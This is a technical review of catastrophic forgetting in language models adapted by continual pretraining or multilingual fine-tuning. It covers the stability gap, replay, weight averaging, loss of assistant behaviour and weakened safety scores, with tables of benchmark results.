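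Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, observed the same thing in language models. They trained OpenLLaMA 3B on 50 billion tokens of medical text from the web. Accuracy on medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens and later rose above its starting level, while perplexity on medical encyclopedia articles fell steadily. Scores on common-sense tests also dipped and recovered. Guo and colleagues think the model was gaining medical knowledge all along but had temporarily lost some of its ability to follow the test's instructions.

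Elhady and colleagues regard the Basque collapse as an extreme case of the stability gap, and the comparison fits in two respects. With English in the training mix, Copain dipped mildly early on, as one would expect from replay. Without any old data, training has no stability component to drive relearning, which would explain why the recovery was so incomplete. The partial recovery must have come from the Basque text itself, perhaps from lists and other repeated patterns.

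The theory doesn't explain why the weights moved so much less when the training data included English. If the gradient from English is near zero at the start, the first steps of the two runs should look alike. Han, Song and Park (2026) suggest a possible reason in *A Deafening Silence*. When a model trains on Korean alone, English words that never occur as the next token get a tiny gradient in the same direction at every step, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales these gradients up to full-sized updates. Even a modest share of English would interrupt this. They tested the idea on Korean, code and mathematics, but not Basque.

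### Four ways of limiting the loss

If the damage occurs early and comes with a large shift in the weights, protecting the model early on or limiting the shift should prevent it. The table shows what happened when Elhady and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B in Basque.

| Training | Basque perplexity | Basque tests | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
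| With 20 percent English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| English in the first 10 percent of steps | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 |
| Basque only, moving average of weights | 2.98 | 34.89 | 42.66 |
| Basque only, LoRA | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 |
| Basque only, half the learning rate | 8.76 | 27.98 | 26.43 |
| Basque only, a tenth of the learning rate | 8.29 | 27.42 | 29.43 |

Mixing in English for only the first 1,000 steps worked as well as mixing it in throughout training. In four comparisons (Basque with both sizes of Llama 2, Arabic and Indonesian), each schedule did better half the time on the target-language tests and half the time on Copain. The short schedule had lower perplexity in all four, probably because it left more room for target-language text. The learning rate had reached its peak by step 1,000, yet dropping English at that point caused no collapse. This supports the idea of a critical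 period, after which a model has already adapted to Basque and has less to change when the English stops.

The second remedy needs no English. Every $\eta$ steps, the training program replaces the weights with a weighted average of their current value $\theta'_t$ and their value $\eta$ steps earlier:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-\eta} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta'_t, \qquad \alpha = 0.92$$

Training then continues from the averaged weights. Elhady and colleagues call this an exponential moving average, with $\eta = 1$ for Basque and Indonesian and $\eta = 10$ for Arabic. The moving average had lower perplexity than training with English in all four comparisons, and its test scores ranged from 1.7 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Copain results varied more. In Arabic the moving average scored 42.76, ten points above the run with English, but with Llama 2 13B in Basque it scored 42.99, about five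 points below.

The Basque result is hard to square with the formula. Write one ordinary training step as $\theta'_t = \theta_{t-1} - \lambda u_t$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $u_t$ is the direction chosen by the training algorithm. With $\eta = 1$,

$$\theta_t = 0.92\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,(\theta_{t-1} - \lambda u_t) = \theta_{t-1} - 0.08\,\lambda u_t$$

This is ordinary training with 8 percent of the learning rate. It should give about the same result as the run with a tenth of the learning rate, which had a perplexity of 8.29 and a Copain score of 29.43. But the moving average reached a perplexity of 2.98 and a Copain score of 42.66. Perhaps the low-rate runs, which were preliminary, differed in some other way, or the code did not match the formula. Until someone resolves this, the Arabic result is better evidence for the method, because with $\eta = 10$ the model takes ten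 full steps before each average and the formula no longer reduces to a lower learning rate.

Unlike the rule that Elhady and colleagues used, an ordinary moving average does not affect training. It is a separate, averaged copy of the weights kept for use at the end. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that such copies generalise better and cope better with noisy labels. Elhady and colleagues' rule is the same as Lookahead, an older method, as Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Forget About It*.

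Kleiman and colleagues compared several kinds of weight averaging on Qwen3-1.7B, which they fine-tuned first on mathematics and then on law. Their own method always averages with the same checkpoint, saved before the law training, and continues training from the averaged weights. An averaged copy kept only for evaluation retained slightly more mathematics than this method but learned less law. In their method, raising the total weight on the earlier checkpoint from 0.25 to 0.75 increased accuracy in mathematics from 69.93 to 73.04 percent and reduced accuracy in law from 91.22 to 88.05 percent. The model was trained on supervised tasks, not raw text, so these results are weak evidence of how well averaging would protect a model learning a language.

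LoRA kept most of the Copain score and changed the weights even less than adding English did, but scores on the Basque tests hardly improved. Elhady and colleagues infer that limiting weight changes too tightly hinders learning the language. Yet LoRA's perplexity on Basque, 3.68, was close to the full update's 3.58, so perplexity did not reveal what LoRA had failed to learn.

The LoRA run is also the best evidence that the collapse of in-context learning doesn't explain the whole effect. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the absence of new abilities to this collapse rather than to a failure to model the new language. But the LoRA model had good Basque perplexity and a Copain score of 39.61, and it still scored 28.03 on the Basque tests, slightly below the model whose in-context learning had collapsed. In-context learning seems to be necessary for high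 scores but not sufficient.

Lower learning rates preserved somewhat more of the Copain score, but still not enough to beat random copying, and they more than doubled the perplexity on Basque.

### Newer models and other languages

Leaving out English had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 55.75 on the Basque tests with English and 54.84 without, and its Copain score hardly changed either way. Elhady and colleagues attribute this to the model's better start in Basque, which made the change of language less abrupt. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because Gemma 2 9B started at almost exactly the same level on the Basque tests but still lost 8 points on Copain without English, and finished 3.4 points behind the version trained with English on the Basque tests.

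Adding English didn't fully protect Llama 2 in the other two languages either. Its Copain score fell from 44.67 to 32.60 after training on Arabic with English and to 30.79 after Indonesian with English, about what random copying would score. The Indonesian run still gained 4 points on the Indonesian tests, so a model can improve on target-language tests while its Copain score falls. A developer therefore can't rely on a 20 percent share of English to preserve in-context learning.

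All the target-language tests were multiple choice except a set of Basque mathematics problems, for which the model had to write out its reasoning. Llama 2 7B solved 2.4 percent of them before training, 9.6 percent after training on Basque with English and 1.86 percent after Basque alone. The moving average reached 5.6 percent. The ranking mostly matches that on the other tests, but all the scores are very low. The team added no language other than English, so it is unclear whether Spanish, for example, would have worked as well for Basque.

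Newer base models still lose a good deal of their earlier abilities when they train on one language alone. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron models on German, with and without replay of general pretraining text. The table compares training on German alone with training on a mix containing 32 percent replay. It shows the loss on held-out German text and the average drop in accuracy over four groups of tests: knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability.

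| Model | German loss, no replay | German loss, with replay | Accuracy drop, no replay | Accuracy drop, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.849 | 1.878 | 19.7 points | 7.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.793 | 1.807 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.777 | 1.753 | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Nemotron-12B | 1.793 | 1.813 | 9.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Nemotron-30B | 1.812 | 1.818 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |

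As with Basque, the loss on the target language was nearly the same with and without replay, but accuracy differed. Without replay, Qwen3.5-9B's scores fell in every group of tests, most of all in the multilingual and common-sense groups. The multilingual group covers French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic as well as German, so it doesn't show whether the models got worse at German tasks. Each run used a single random seed, which makes small differences between rows unreliable, but in every row the drop was roughly two to three times as large without replay as with it.

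Thede and colleagues also averaged weights after training, which costs almost nothing. They mixed the original model $\theta_0$ with the model trained on German alone, $\theta_A$:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_A$$

For Qwen3.5-9B, $\lambda = 0.8$ gave a German loss of 1.809 and an accuracy drop of 5.1 points, close to what 32 percent replay achieved and half the drop without it. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.6 reduced the drop to 2.0 points but raised the German loss to 1.853.

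## What does an instruction-tuned model lose when it is pretrained on raw text?

An instruction-tuned model trained further on raw text loses much of its behaviour as an assistant, usually well before it loses knowledge. In one set of experiments, the score for answer quality fell by two thirds after training on 200 million tokens, while the score on English exam questions fell by 6 percent.

The Llama 2 base models that Elhady and colleagues trained on Basque had no assistant behaviour to lose, but an instruction-tuned model does. When it is trained on raw text, its replies to users are likely to become more like document text, because the same weights produce both. Raw text contains no chat template and few questions with answers, so the training does not correct the replies if they get worse.

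If a chat template has its own token for ending an answer, that token never appears in raw text. Pretraining on raw text may therefore make the model gradually less likely to stop, through the same effect that Han, Song and Park described for English words missing from Korean text. This is an inference from their result.

*The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, reports that training instruction-tuned models on plain sentences without a template strongly degraded their instruction following. The team found this while preparing its experiments and then wrapped every sentence as a user's message.

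### Llama 2 Chat after a billion tokens of Chinese

In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's assistant version of Llama 2 7B, on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages, updating all of its weights. When asked in Chinese about Mexico City, the original model answered in English with numbered points on history and population. The adapted model answered in Chinese. Its first statements were reasonable, but then it kept repeating that the city has a long history and rich cultural resources. When asked how climate change affects ecosystems, the adapted model introduced a list of the main effects, but every item repeated the introduction.

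To measure this, Li and Lee gave the models 2,000 sentences from TED talks in each language and counted repeated sequences of $n$ tokens in the prompt and reply together:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-token sequences}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-token sequences}}$$

For example, the text A B C D A B C D A contains six sequences of four tokens, four of them different, so its rep-4 is 1/3.

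They also tested the Llama 2 base model, which makes it possible to work out how much of the effect of instruction tuning the Chinese text undid:

$$\text{share undone} = \frac{\text{chat} - \text{adapted}}{\text{chat} - \text{base}}$$

| Measure | Base | Chat | Chat after Chinese text | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Chinese to Chinese prompts (%) | 79.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 | 105% |
| Repetition, Chinese prompts (rep-4) | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.552 | 65% |
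| Repetition, English prompts (rep-4) | 0.843 | 0.080 | 0.137 | 7% |
| Toxicity, Chinese | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 | 22% |
| Toxicity, English | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Truthfulness, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 32% |
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 79% |
| English exam questions (MMLU) | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 | |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 32.2 | 32.9 | 33.4 | |

The last two rows have no share because instruction tuning had barely changed those scores. Knowledge held up, and scores on two English common-sense tests fell by less than 2 points. The repetition looks like a partial return to the base model, which repeats itself even more. The repetition did not come from the training text, whose rep-4 was only 0.141.

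The switch to Chinese is an improvement for users who write in Chinese, but it makes the rest of the table harder to interpret. The original model answered 99 percent of the Chinese prompts in English, so its repetition of 0.103 describes English text, and its Chinese may always have been as repetitive as the retrained model's. The same applies to toxicity, which Li and Lee measured by translating the replies into English for a classifier. The training may therefore have exposed existing problems in the model's Chinese as well as causing it to lose abilities. The fall in English truthfulness is harder to explain this way.

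Li and Lee also tried to prevent the damage by freezing the first or last ten layers, freezing the attention or feed-forward parts of every layer, or training small adapters such as LoRA. None of these methods solved the problem. They mostly changed how often the model replied in Chinese, which ranged from 1 to 91 percent of the time across the variants. If the English replies kept the original repetition rate of 0.103, the Chinese replies had a rate between 0.59 and 0.67 in all nine versions that used Chinese for at least a quarter of their replies, including the full update. So freezing did little to improve the Chinese. One type of adapter preserved nearly all the original behaviour, but it almost always replied in English.

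### The same loss without a new language

Li and Lee changed both the language of the text and its format. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on recent news articles to update its knowledge rather than teach it a new language. On IFEval, the share of prompts for which the model met every condition fell from 35.3 percent to 29.2 after 100 million tokens, 26.8 after 500 million and 22.6 after a billion. The base model scored 9.1, so training on a billion tokens of news removed about half of the gain from instruction tuning. MMLU rose from 63.8 to 65.5.

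They scored GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, in two ways, one stricter about how the model gives its answer. The original model scored 75 on both. After pretraining on a billion tokens of news, it scored 68.0 on the lenient version and 55.4 on the strict one. Nearly two thirds of the drop in the strict score therefore came from answers that were right but no longer in the expected form.

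### OLMo 2 in five languages

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) report a larger and more recent measurement in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. The paper proposes freezing the weights most important for English and compares this with updating all the weights. The researchers started from the 7 and 13 billion weight versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a separate copy, without the chat template, on 200 million tokens of web text in each of five languages: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. English is at least 840 times as common as any of these in Common Crawl.

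The table gives average scores out of 100 over the five languages, before and after a full update. AlpacaEval is the percentage of replies that a judge model prefers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length, and HumanEval is a set of Python problems.

| Test | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 67.5 → 45.6 | 76.3 → 44.8 |
| Answer quality (AlpacaEval) | 32.6 → 10.4 | 37.2 → 14.5 |
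| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 79.6 → 60.8 | 85.3 → 74.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 44.5 → 22.2 | 52.4 → 30.3 |
| Safety | 85.1 → 79.7 | 82.1 → 73.7 |
| English reading | 88.0 → 84.2 | 89.7 → 89.2 |
| English exam questions (MMLU) | 61.8 → 58.0 | 66.5 → 64.7 |
| Target-language reading | 33.4 → 39.3 | 37.4 → 49.2 |
| Target-language exam questions | 30.4 → 32.5 | 32.9 → 36.1 |
| English to target language | 20.1 → 30.7 | 22.4 → 33.6 |
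| Target language to English | 30.0 → 42.8 | 33.3 → 40.1 |

The models learned a good deal, and their translation improved in both directions. The Japanese Swallow models, which were built from Llama 2, became slightly worse at translating into English. Llama 2 could already translate Japanese acceptably, while OLMo 2 started out knowing very little of these five languages. The gains on the exam questions are modest, given that guessing among four options would score 25%.

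The larger model kept more of its arithmetic and English knowledge than the smaller one but lost even more points on instruction following.

Losses also differed by language. Hausa and Amharic belong to the same language family and have the same tiny share of Common Crawl, but Hausa uses the Latin alphabet and Amharic has its own script. The 7-billion-weight model's IFEval score fell to 41.7 after Hausa and 49.5 after Amharic, and its coding score fell to 12.8 after Hausa and 26.8 after Amharic. Igbo, which also uses the Latin alphabet, did the most damage to instruction following at both model sizes. This is consistent with French's point that new patterns do the most harm when their inputs resemble old ones but need different outputs. Amharic may also have caused less forgetting because the model saw less of it. OLMo 2 kept its original vocabulary, and tokenizers built mainly for English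 cut Amharic into many small pieces, so 200 million tokens probably contain much less Amharic than Hausa.

### Does behaviour go before knowledge?

Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained the smaller model on only 20 million tokens of Igbo, which gives a rough idea of the order in which the losses occur.

| Test | Before | 20 million tokens | 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality (AlpacaEval) | 32.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
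| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 79.6 | 68.5 | about 60 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 67.5 | 64.5 | 36.9 |
| Safety | 85.1 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| English to Igbo | 23.0 | 30.9 | 36.7 |
| Igbo exam questions | 32.3 | 34.9 | 36.0 |

Training on a tenth of the text produced more than half of the improvement in Igbo translation and most of the improvement on exam questions. By then, the model had also lost nearly half of its AlpacaEval score, and more than half of its eventual decline in arithmetic had happened. Its instruction following, measured by IFEval, had barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed these losses. Its score on English exam questions had fallen by only 1.4 points.

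Behaviour seems to be lost before knowledge partly because of how the tests work. Multiple-choice questions only require the model to pick an answer, whereas AlpacaEval and IFEval require whole replies, in which one mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose, for example, that an adapted model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each token. It would get a one-token answer right 99 percent of the time but a 300-token reply only about 5 percent of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). GSM8K and HumanEval measure skill rather than behaviour, but they also require written answers, and scores on both fell sharply. The size of the loss may therefore depend as much on whether a test requires a written answer as on whether it measures behaviour or knowledge.

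According to *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for measuring forgetting after post-training, most earlier studies looked mainly at knowledge and left behaviour and interaction largely unexplored. An adapted assistant appears to lose least on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so those studies may have understated how much these models forget.

When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the newer OLMo 3 7B Instruct on Igbo with a full update, its IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 71.7 and its AlpacaEval score from 29.7 to 28.0. OLMo 2 of the same size had lost 31 and 27 points on these tests. But OLMo 3's arithmetic score fell from 85.3 to 66.6, about as far as OLMo 2's. They tried only one language, and it is unclear from their experiment which change between the two generations made the difference. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that chat ability will inevitably be lost, or that a model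 that still chats well can still do arithmetic.

### Answers that mix languages

An adapted model may also answer an English question partly in the target language. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a model trained on Igbo began its answer to a question about caring for a wooden table with "To take care nke a wood table, clean ya na a soft duster", mixing Igbo function words into an English sentence.

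They counted mixed-language replies on AlpacaEval with a language identifier, treating a reply as mixed if the identifier was less than 0.9 confident that it was English. The rates were 6.4 and 16.9 percent for two methods that update only some of the weights. They did not report a rate for the full update, which did worse than both on AlpacaEval, so it probably mixes languages at least as often. Li and Lee's check would have missed most of this mixing because it assigned a single language to each reply. It classified 99.6 percent of their adapted model's replies to English prompts as English.

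The model can also get worse at following instructions in the target language. There are few good tests of this for languages like Hausa, so Yamaguchi and colleagues used translation as a stand-in. They wrote the translation requests in the target language and checked whether each reply stayed in the requested language, had as many sentences as the reference translation and ended with the right punctuation, which the prompts did not mention. Before adaptation, 76.9 percent of the smaller model's English-to-Hausa translations passed all three checks. After a full update on Hausa, only 2.2 percent passed, even though the overlap with the reference translations had risen from 24.4 to 38.6. In Igbo the pass rate fell from 79.8 to 39.8 percent. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that models learn linguistic patterns from raw text but get only weak signals about format.

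### Safety behaviour

Models learn to refuse harmful requests in post-training, so pretraining on raw text can weaken this behavior too. In OLMo 2, safety scores fell by an average of about 5 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger, less than the losses in instruction following. Some languages caused bigger drops, and the larger model's score fell from 82.1 to 65.7 after pretraining on Hausa.

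Continual pretraining can weaken a model's safety guardrails even when the raw text contains nothing harmful. *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of models adapted to telecommunications, warns that continual pretraining on a specialised corpus without safety examples can bypass these guardrails. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same problem in supervised fine-tuning. Training Llama 2 and Mistral on harmless arithmetic, sentiment or code data made attacks succeed more often, which the paper treats as catastrophic forgetting.

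*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning reduces safety because of the data's content or because of the training process itself. When a model was fine-tuned on its own answers to a dataset's questions, its safety improved after one pass over the data and ended only slightly below where it started. Fine-tuning on the dataset's supplied answers reduced safety much more. The paper concludes that safety suffers because the content is new to the model. If that also holds for raw text, pretraining on a language the model has hardly seen should be especially risky.

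Safety scores in the target language can rise, however. In the earlier *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on raw text in seven languages, updating only the outermost layers and the vocabulary. The adapted models generally beat the originals on safety tests translated into the target languages, though Llama 3.1 lost 14 points on truthfulness. Li and Lee found more toxic output in Chinese, but the two results may not conflict, because Li and Lee classified text that the model had written, while two of the three tests here measured whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to harmful ones. A model that understands a language better may do better on these probability tests without being any safer to talk to.

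### Erased or hidden

As the early relearning experiments suggested, a lost ability may only be hidden, and if so, a different prompt or a little retraining should bring it back. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan studied this in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper, among several others, as evidence that apparently lost abilities can return under other prompts or survive in a model's internal representations.

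Luo and colleagues tested when an ability is hidden and when it is gone. They trained a small eight-layer model on passages randomly chosen to be in English or French, then continued with English only. The model stopped writing in French long before step 100 of the English-only training. To see whether it still understood French, they compared its internal representations of normal sentences with those of the same sentences with the tokens shuffled. If the two don't differ, the model has lost the language. This loss began only after about 100 steps. When they added French back to the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but after that point it relearned French much more slowly. They found the same sequence with English and Turkish.

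Their explanation rests on the way Adam moves the weights. Each update has a size of roughly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates to a weight keep pointing the same way, the weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To move a distance $d$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

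The training data consistently discourages the old behaviour, so halving the learning rate would double the time until the behaviour disappears. Nothing in the data discourages the underlying knowledge, which erodes as random changes add up, so halving the learning rate would quadruple the time until it is lost. In experiments on an artificial grammar, changing the learning rate shifted both times as predicted. Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss of knowledge but did not affect the loss of the behaviour.

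This fits the finding that assistant behaviour is lost first, but the experiments differ from adapting a model to a new language. Their later training data was a narrower selection of what the model already knew, whereas Igbo web text is mostly new to OLMo 2. In a side experiment with new grammar rules, forgetting and relearning proceeded differently, which the paper left for later work.

In their work on chat models, Yamaguchi and colleagues tried two repairs on the adapted Llama 3.1. Copying back the original vectors for the chat template's special tokens gave a score of 34 on IFEval, about the same as with no repair. Averaging the other weights with the original model's gave 39, and doing both gave 47. The special tokens matter, but much of the loss comes from changes elsewhere in the model.

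*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) repairs fine-tuned models without further training. The method takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, splits each matrix of differences into components by size, and keeps only the large ones, assuming that these carry the new task and the many small ones are noise. Over 14 combinations of model and task, it undid 81 percent of the damage on average and kept 97 percent of the accuracy on the new task. It also restored safety behaviour without safety data. The paper studied supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to training on raw text in a new language, where the useful change is probably spread over many more components.

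Both repairs use the original weights, so neither can prove that the adapted model retained the ability on its own. They do show that some of the damage was not necessary for learning the new material. Jindal and colleagues' arithmetic scores are more direct evidence of hidden ability, because their model often still reached the right number but presented it in the wrong form.

What the model loses probably depends largely on how long it is trained. Li and Lee's run took about 250 steps of 4 million tokens each, while each OLMo 2 run took 12,208 steps on small batches. If Luo and colleagues are right that accumulated noise erases abilities, the OLMo 2 runs are more likely than Li and Lee's to have destroyed them outright. Luo and colleagues' threshold of 100 steps can't be applied to either case because it comes from a very small model. Giving the adapted OLMo 2 models and the base model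 the same brief instruction tuning, then comparing the results, would directly test whether the abilities were destroyed.

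## Does continual pretraining forget less than fine-tuning on instructions?

There is no good evidence that continual pretraining causes less forgetting than instruction fine-tuning in a model that already works as an assistant. The claim that it does rests mainly on *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*. Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022) found almost no forgetting after five rounds of further pretraining, but they retrained each model on the old task before testing it. If a model already follows English instructions, fine-tuning it on instructions in other languages can also do heavy damage, though how much depends on the model and the data.

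### Five rounds of physics abstracts

Cossu and colleagues started from RoBERTa and BERT, two small models that learn by filling in missing words. This training is self-supervised, meaning the right answers come from the text itself, as they do when a model predicts the next token. The researchers trained both models further on abstracts of physics papers in five rounds, without replay. Each round covered two branches of physics, with 10,000 abstracts from each.

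They measured forgetting on two tasks that have little to do with physics. One was judging the sentiment of tweets, and the other, QNLI, was deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. After each round they copied the model, replaced the copy's last layer with a random one and trained the copy on labelled examples of the task. They did the same with the original model and compared the accuracies.

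| Model and task | Original | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 93.40 | 92.90 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.73 | 92.07 |
| BERT, sentiment | 93.05 | 92.45 |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.43 | 90.01 |

Even when the copies saw the labelled examples only once, the losses were at most 1.2 points.

To find out why, Cossu and colleagues turned to image models, where they could vary the kind of training. They trained three models on five rounds of nature photographs and tested them on recognising objects, again after retraining. ResNet and ViT, which learned by classifying labelled pictures, fell from 94.7 to 74.4 percent and from 90.6 to 77.4 percent. BEiT, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, fell only from 90.2 to 86.5 percent. They concluded that self-supervised training protects against forgetting and that supervised training causes it. The gap was smaller in versions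 twice as deep, where ViT lost about 5 points and BEiT almost none.

The team's comparison for text was less careful. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the abstracts in five successive rounds, and at the end it averaged 20 percent accuracy across them, which means it got only the last one right. But they tested this model without giving it the chance to relearn the old task that the pretrained models had, so part of the difference comes from the test.

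The pretrained models also show signs of some forgetting. With a simple classifier on top, BERT scored lower on all ten further tasks after training on the physics abstracts, by 2.7 points on average. RoBERTa scored lower on nine, and its average fell by 2.5 points. Cossu and colleagues see no clear forgetting in these results. The losses are small, but scores fell in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

The experiments show that the features a model needs for old tasks mostly survive. This is useful to a developer who plans to repeat post-training after adapting a model. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant that people will use straight away, because users don't retrain the model on thousands of labelled examples before asking it a question. The OLMo 2 assistants that lost most of their answer quality after 200 million tokens of web text might still have done well on a test like Cossu's.

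The explanation from image research may not carry over either. Instruction tuning is usually called supervised, but it has no class labels or new output layer, and it uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. Self-supervised training can also do serious harm when the model is tested without being retrained first. Elhady and colleagues found that training on Basque alone cut Llama 2 7B's in-context learning score by more than half.

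### Danish helps English and Icelandic harms it

The physics abstracts were in English, like most of the text RoBERTa and BERT had already been trained on. In *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*, Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues (2023) tested a change of language. They trained models from scratch on English, then on Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian in every possible order, with roughly 73 billion tokens per language. The models had 126 million, 356 million and 1.3 billion weights. After each stage, they measured the loss on held-out text in each language, with no retraining. The table shows the largest model's loss on English and the corresponding perplexity.

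| Languages in order of training | English loss | English perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.79 | 16.3 |
| English, Norwegian | 2.73 | 15.3 |
| English, Danish | 2.57 | 13.1 |
| English, Icelandic | 3.89 | 48.9 |
| English, Icelandic, Danish | 2.61 | 13.6 |
| English, Danish, Icelandic | 3.57 | 35.5 |

Training on Icelandic made the models worse at English whatever the order of the languages, and training on Danish always made them better. Norwegian usually helped a little but slightly hurt when it came straight after Danish. The models' English recovered when training moved from Icelandic to Danish.

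The later languages affected each other too. The largest model's loss on Norwegian rose from 2.48 to 2.94 after training on Danish and to 4.43 after Icelandic. But models nearly always learned a new language better if they already knew others.

Danish text can improve a model's English because web text in one language contains some of another. A language identifier classified 3.2 percent of the Norwegian documents as English, 1.3 percent of the Danish and 0.5 percent of the Icelandic. If the English documents were of average length, the Danish stage included about a billion tokens of English, which amounts to accidental replay. The losses of monolingual models support this explanation. A model trained only on the Danish corpus reached a loss of 2.92 on English, close to the English model's 2.79, while one trained only on the Icelandic corpus reached 4.15.

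Stray English can't be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian corpus had more than twice as much of it as the Danish one and helped less. Gogoulou and colleagues therefore propose similarity of grammar as a second factor. On a scale where higher means more similar, Danish scores 0.50 against English, Norwegian 0.41 and Icelandic 0.21. But with only three languages, many measures would put them in this order, so the role of grammar is a guess that fits the data.

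The largest model forgot at least as much English as the smallest. Training on Icelandic raised the English loss by 0.98 in the smallest model and by 1.10 in the largest, which had ten times as many weights.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* studied the problem at a larger scale, with Llama-type models and 100 billion tokens in each language. It reports that replay and gradient alignment, a technique that favours updates that help with both old and new data, each gave stable learning without forgetting. Together with the Danish result, this suggests that old material in the new data, or the training method, protects a model from forgetting. Self-supervised training alone doesn't seem to be enough.

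### Fine-tuning an English assistant on instructions in eleven languages

Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, tested fine-tuning on instructions with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the first phase, a model learns to follow instructions in English. The team either fine-tuned the base model on Alpaca, a public set of English instructions and answers, or used the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the second phase, the team updated all the weights on MultiAlpaca, which starts from Alpaca's tasks translated into 11 languages, including French, Arabic and Thai, with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

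The table gives average scores out of 100. The English average covers IFEval, AlpacaEval, MMLU, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and summarisation. The multilingual average covers question answering, exam questions and summarisation.

| Model after the first phase | English, before → after | Multilingual, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with Alpaca | 34.3 → 37.1 | 23.8 → 33.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.9 → 33.2 | 26.2 → 30.2 |
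| Llama 3 8B with Alpaca | 24.7 → 26.5 | 39.7 → 42.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.2 → 17.8 | 40.5 → 30.1 |

The models fine-tuned on Alpaca improved in both columns. The instruction-tuned models released by developers lost a quarter to a half of their English average, and Llama 3 8B Instruct also got worse at the other languages. Its IFEval score fell from 73.5 to 18.2, and its HellaSwag score from 53.3 to 27.8, where random guessing would score 25.

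Aggarwal and colleagues explain the difference by how alike the two sets of instructions are. They ran 500 random samples from each dataset through a sentence encoder that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. They averaged the vectors, scaled each average to length 1, and took the product:

$$\text{similarity}(D_1, D_2) = \langle E(D_1), E(D_2)\rangle$$

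The similarity between Alpaca and MultiAlpaca was 0.924. The training data for Mistral 7B Instruct is not public, so they compared its answers to a set of test prompts with MultiAlpaca instead, and the similarity was 0.746. They found that the second phase changed the internal representations of English prompts three to four times as much in Mistral 7B Instruct as in the Alpaca version.

Their experiments can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the developers' assistants had more to lose because they were better to begin with. Training a model on Alpaca and then on a multilingual dataset that doesn't match it would distinguish the two explanations. The team computed the similarity of such a pair, 0.792, but did not report English scores for a model trained on it. The Alpaca models are also not much use as a remedy, because after both phases each still had a lower English average than the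 developer's assistant had at the start.

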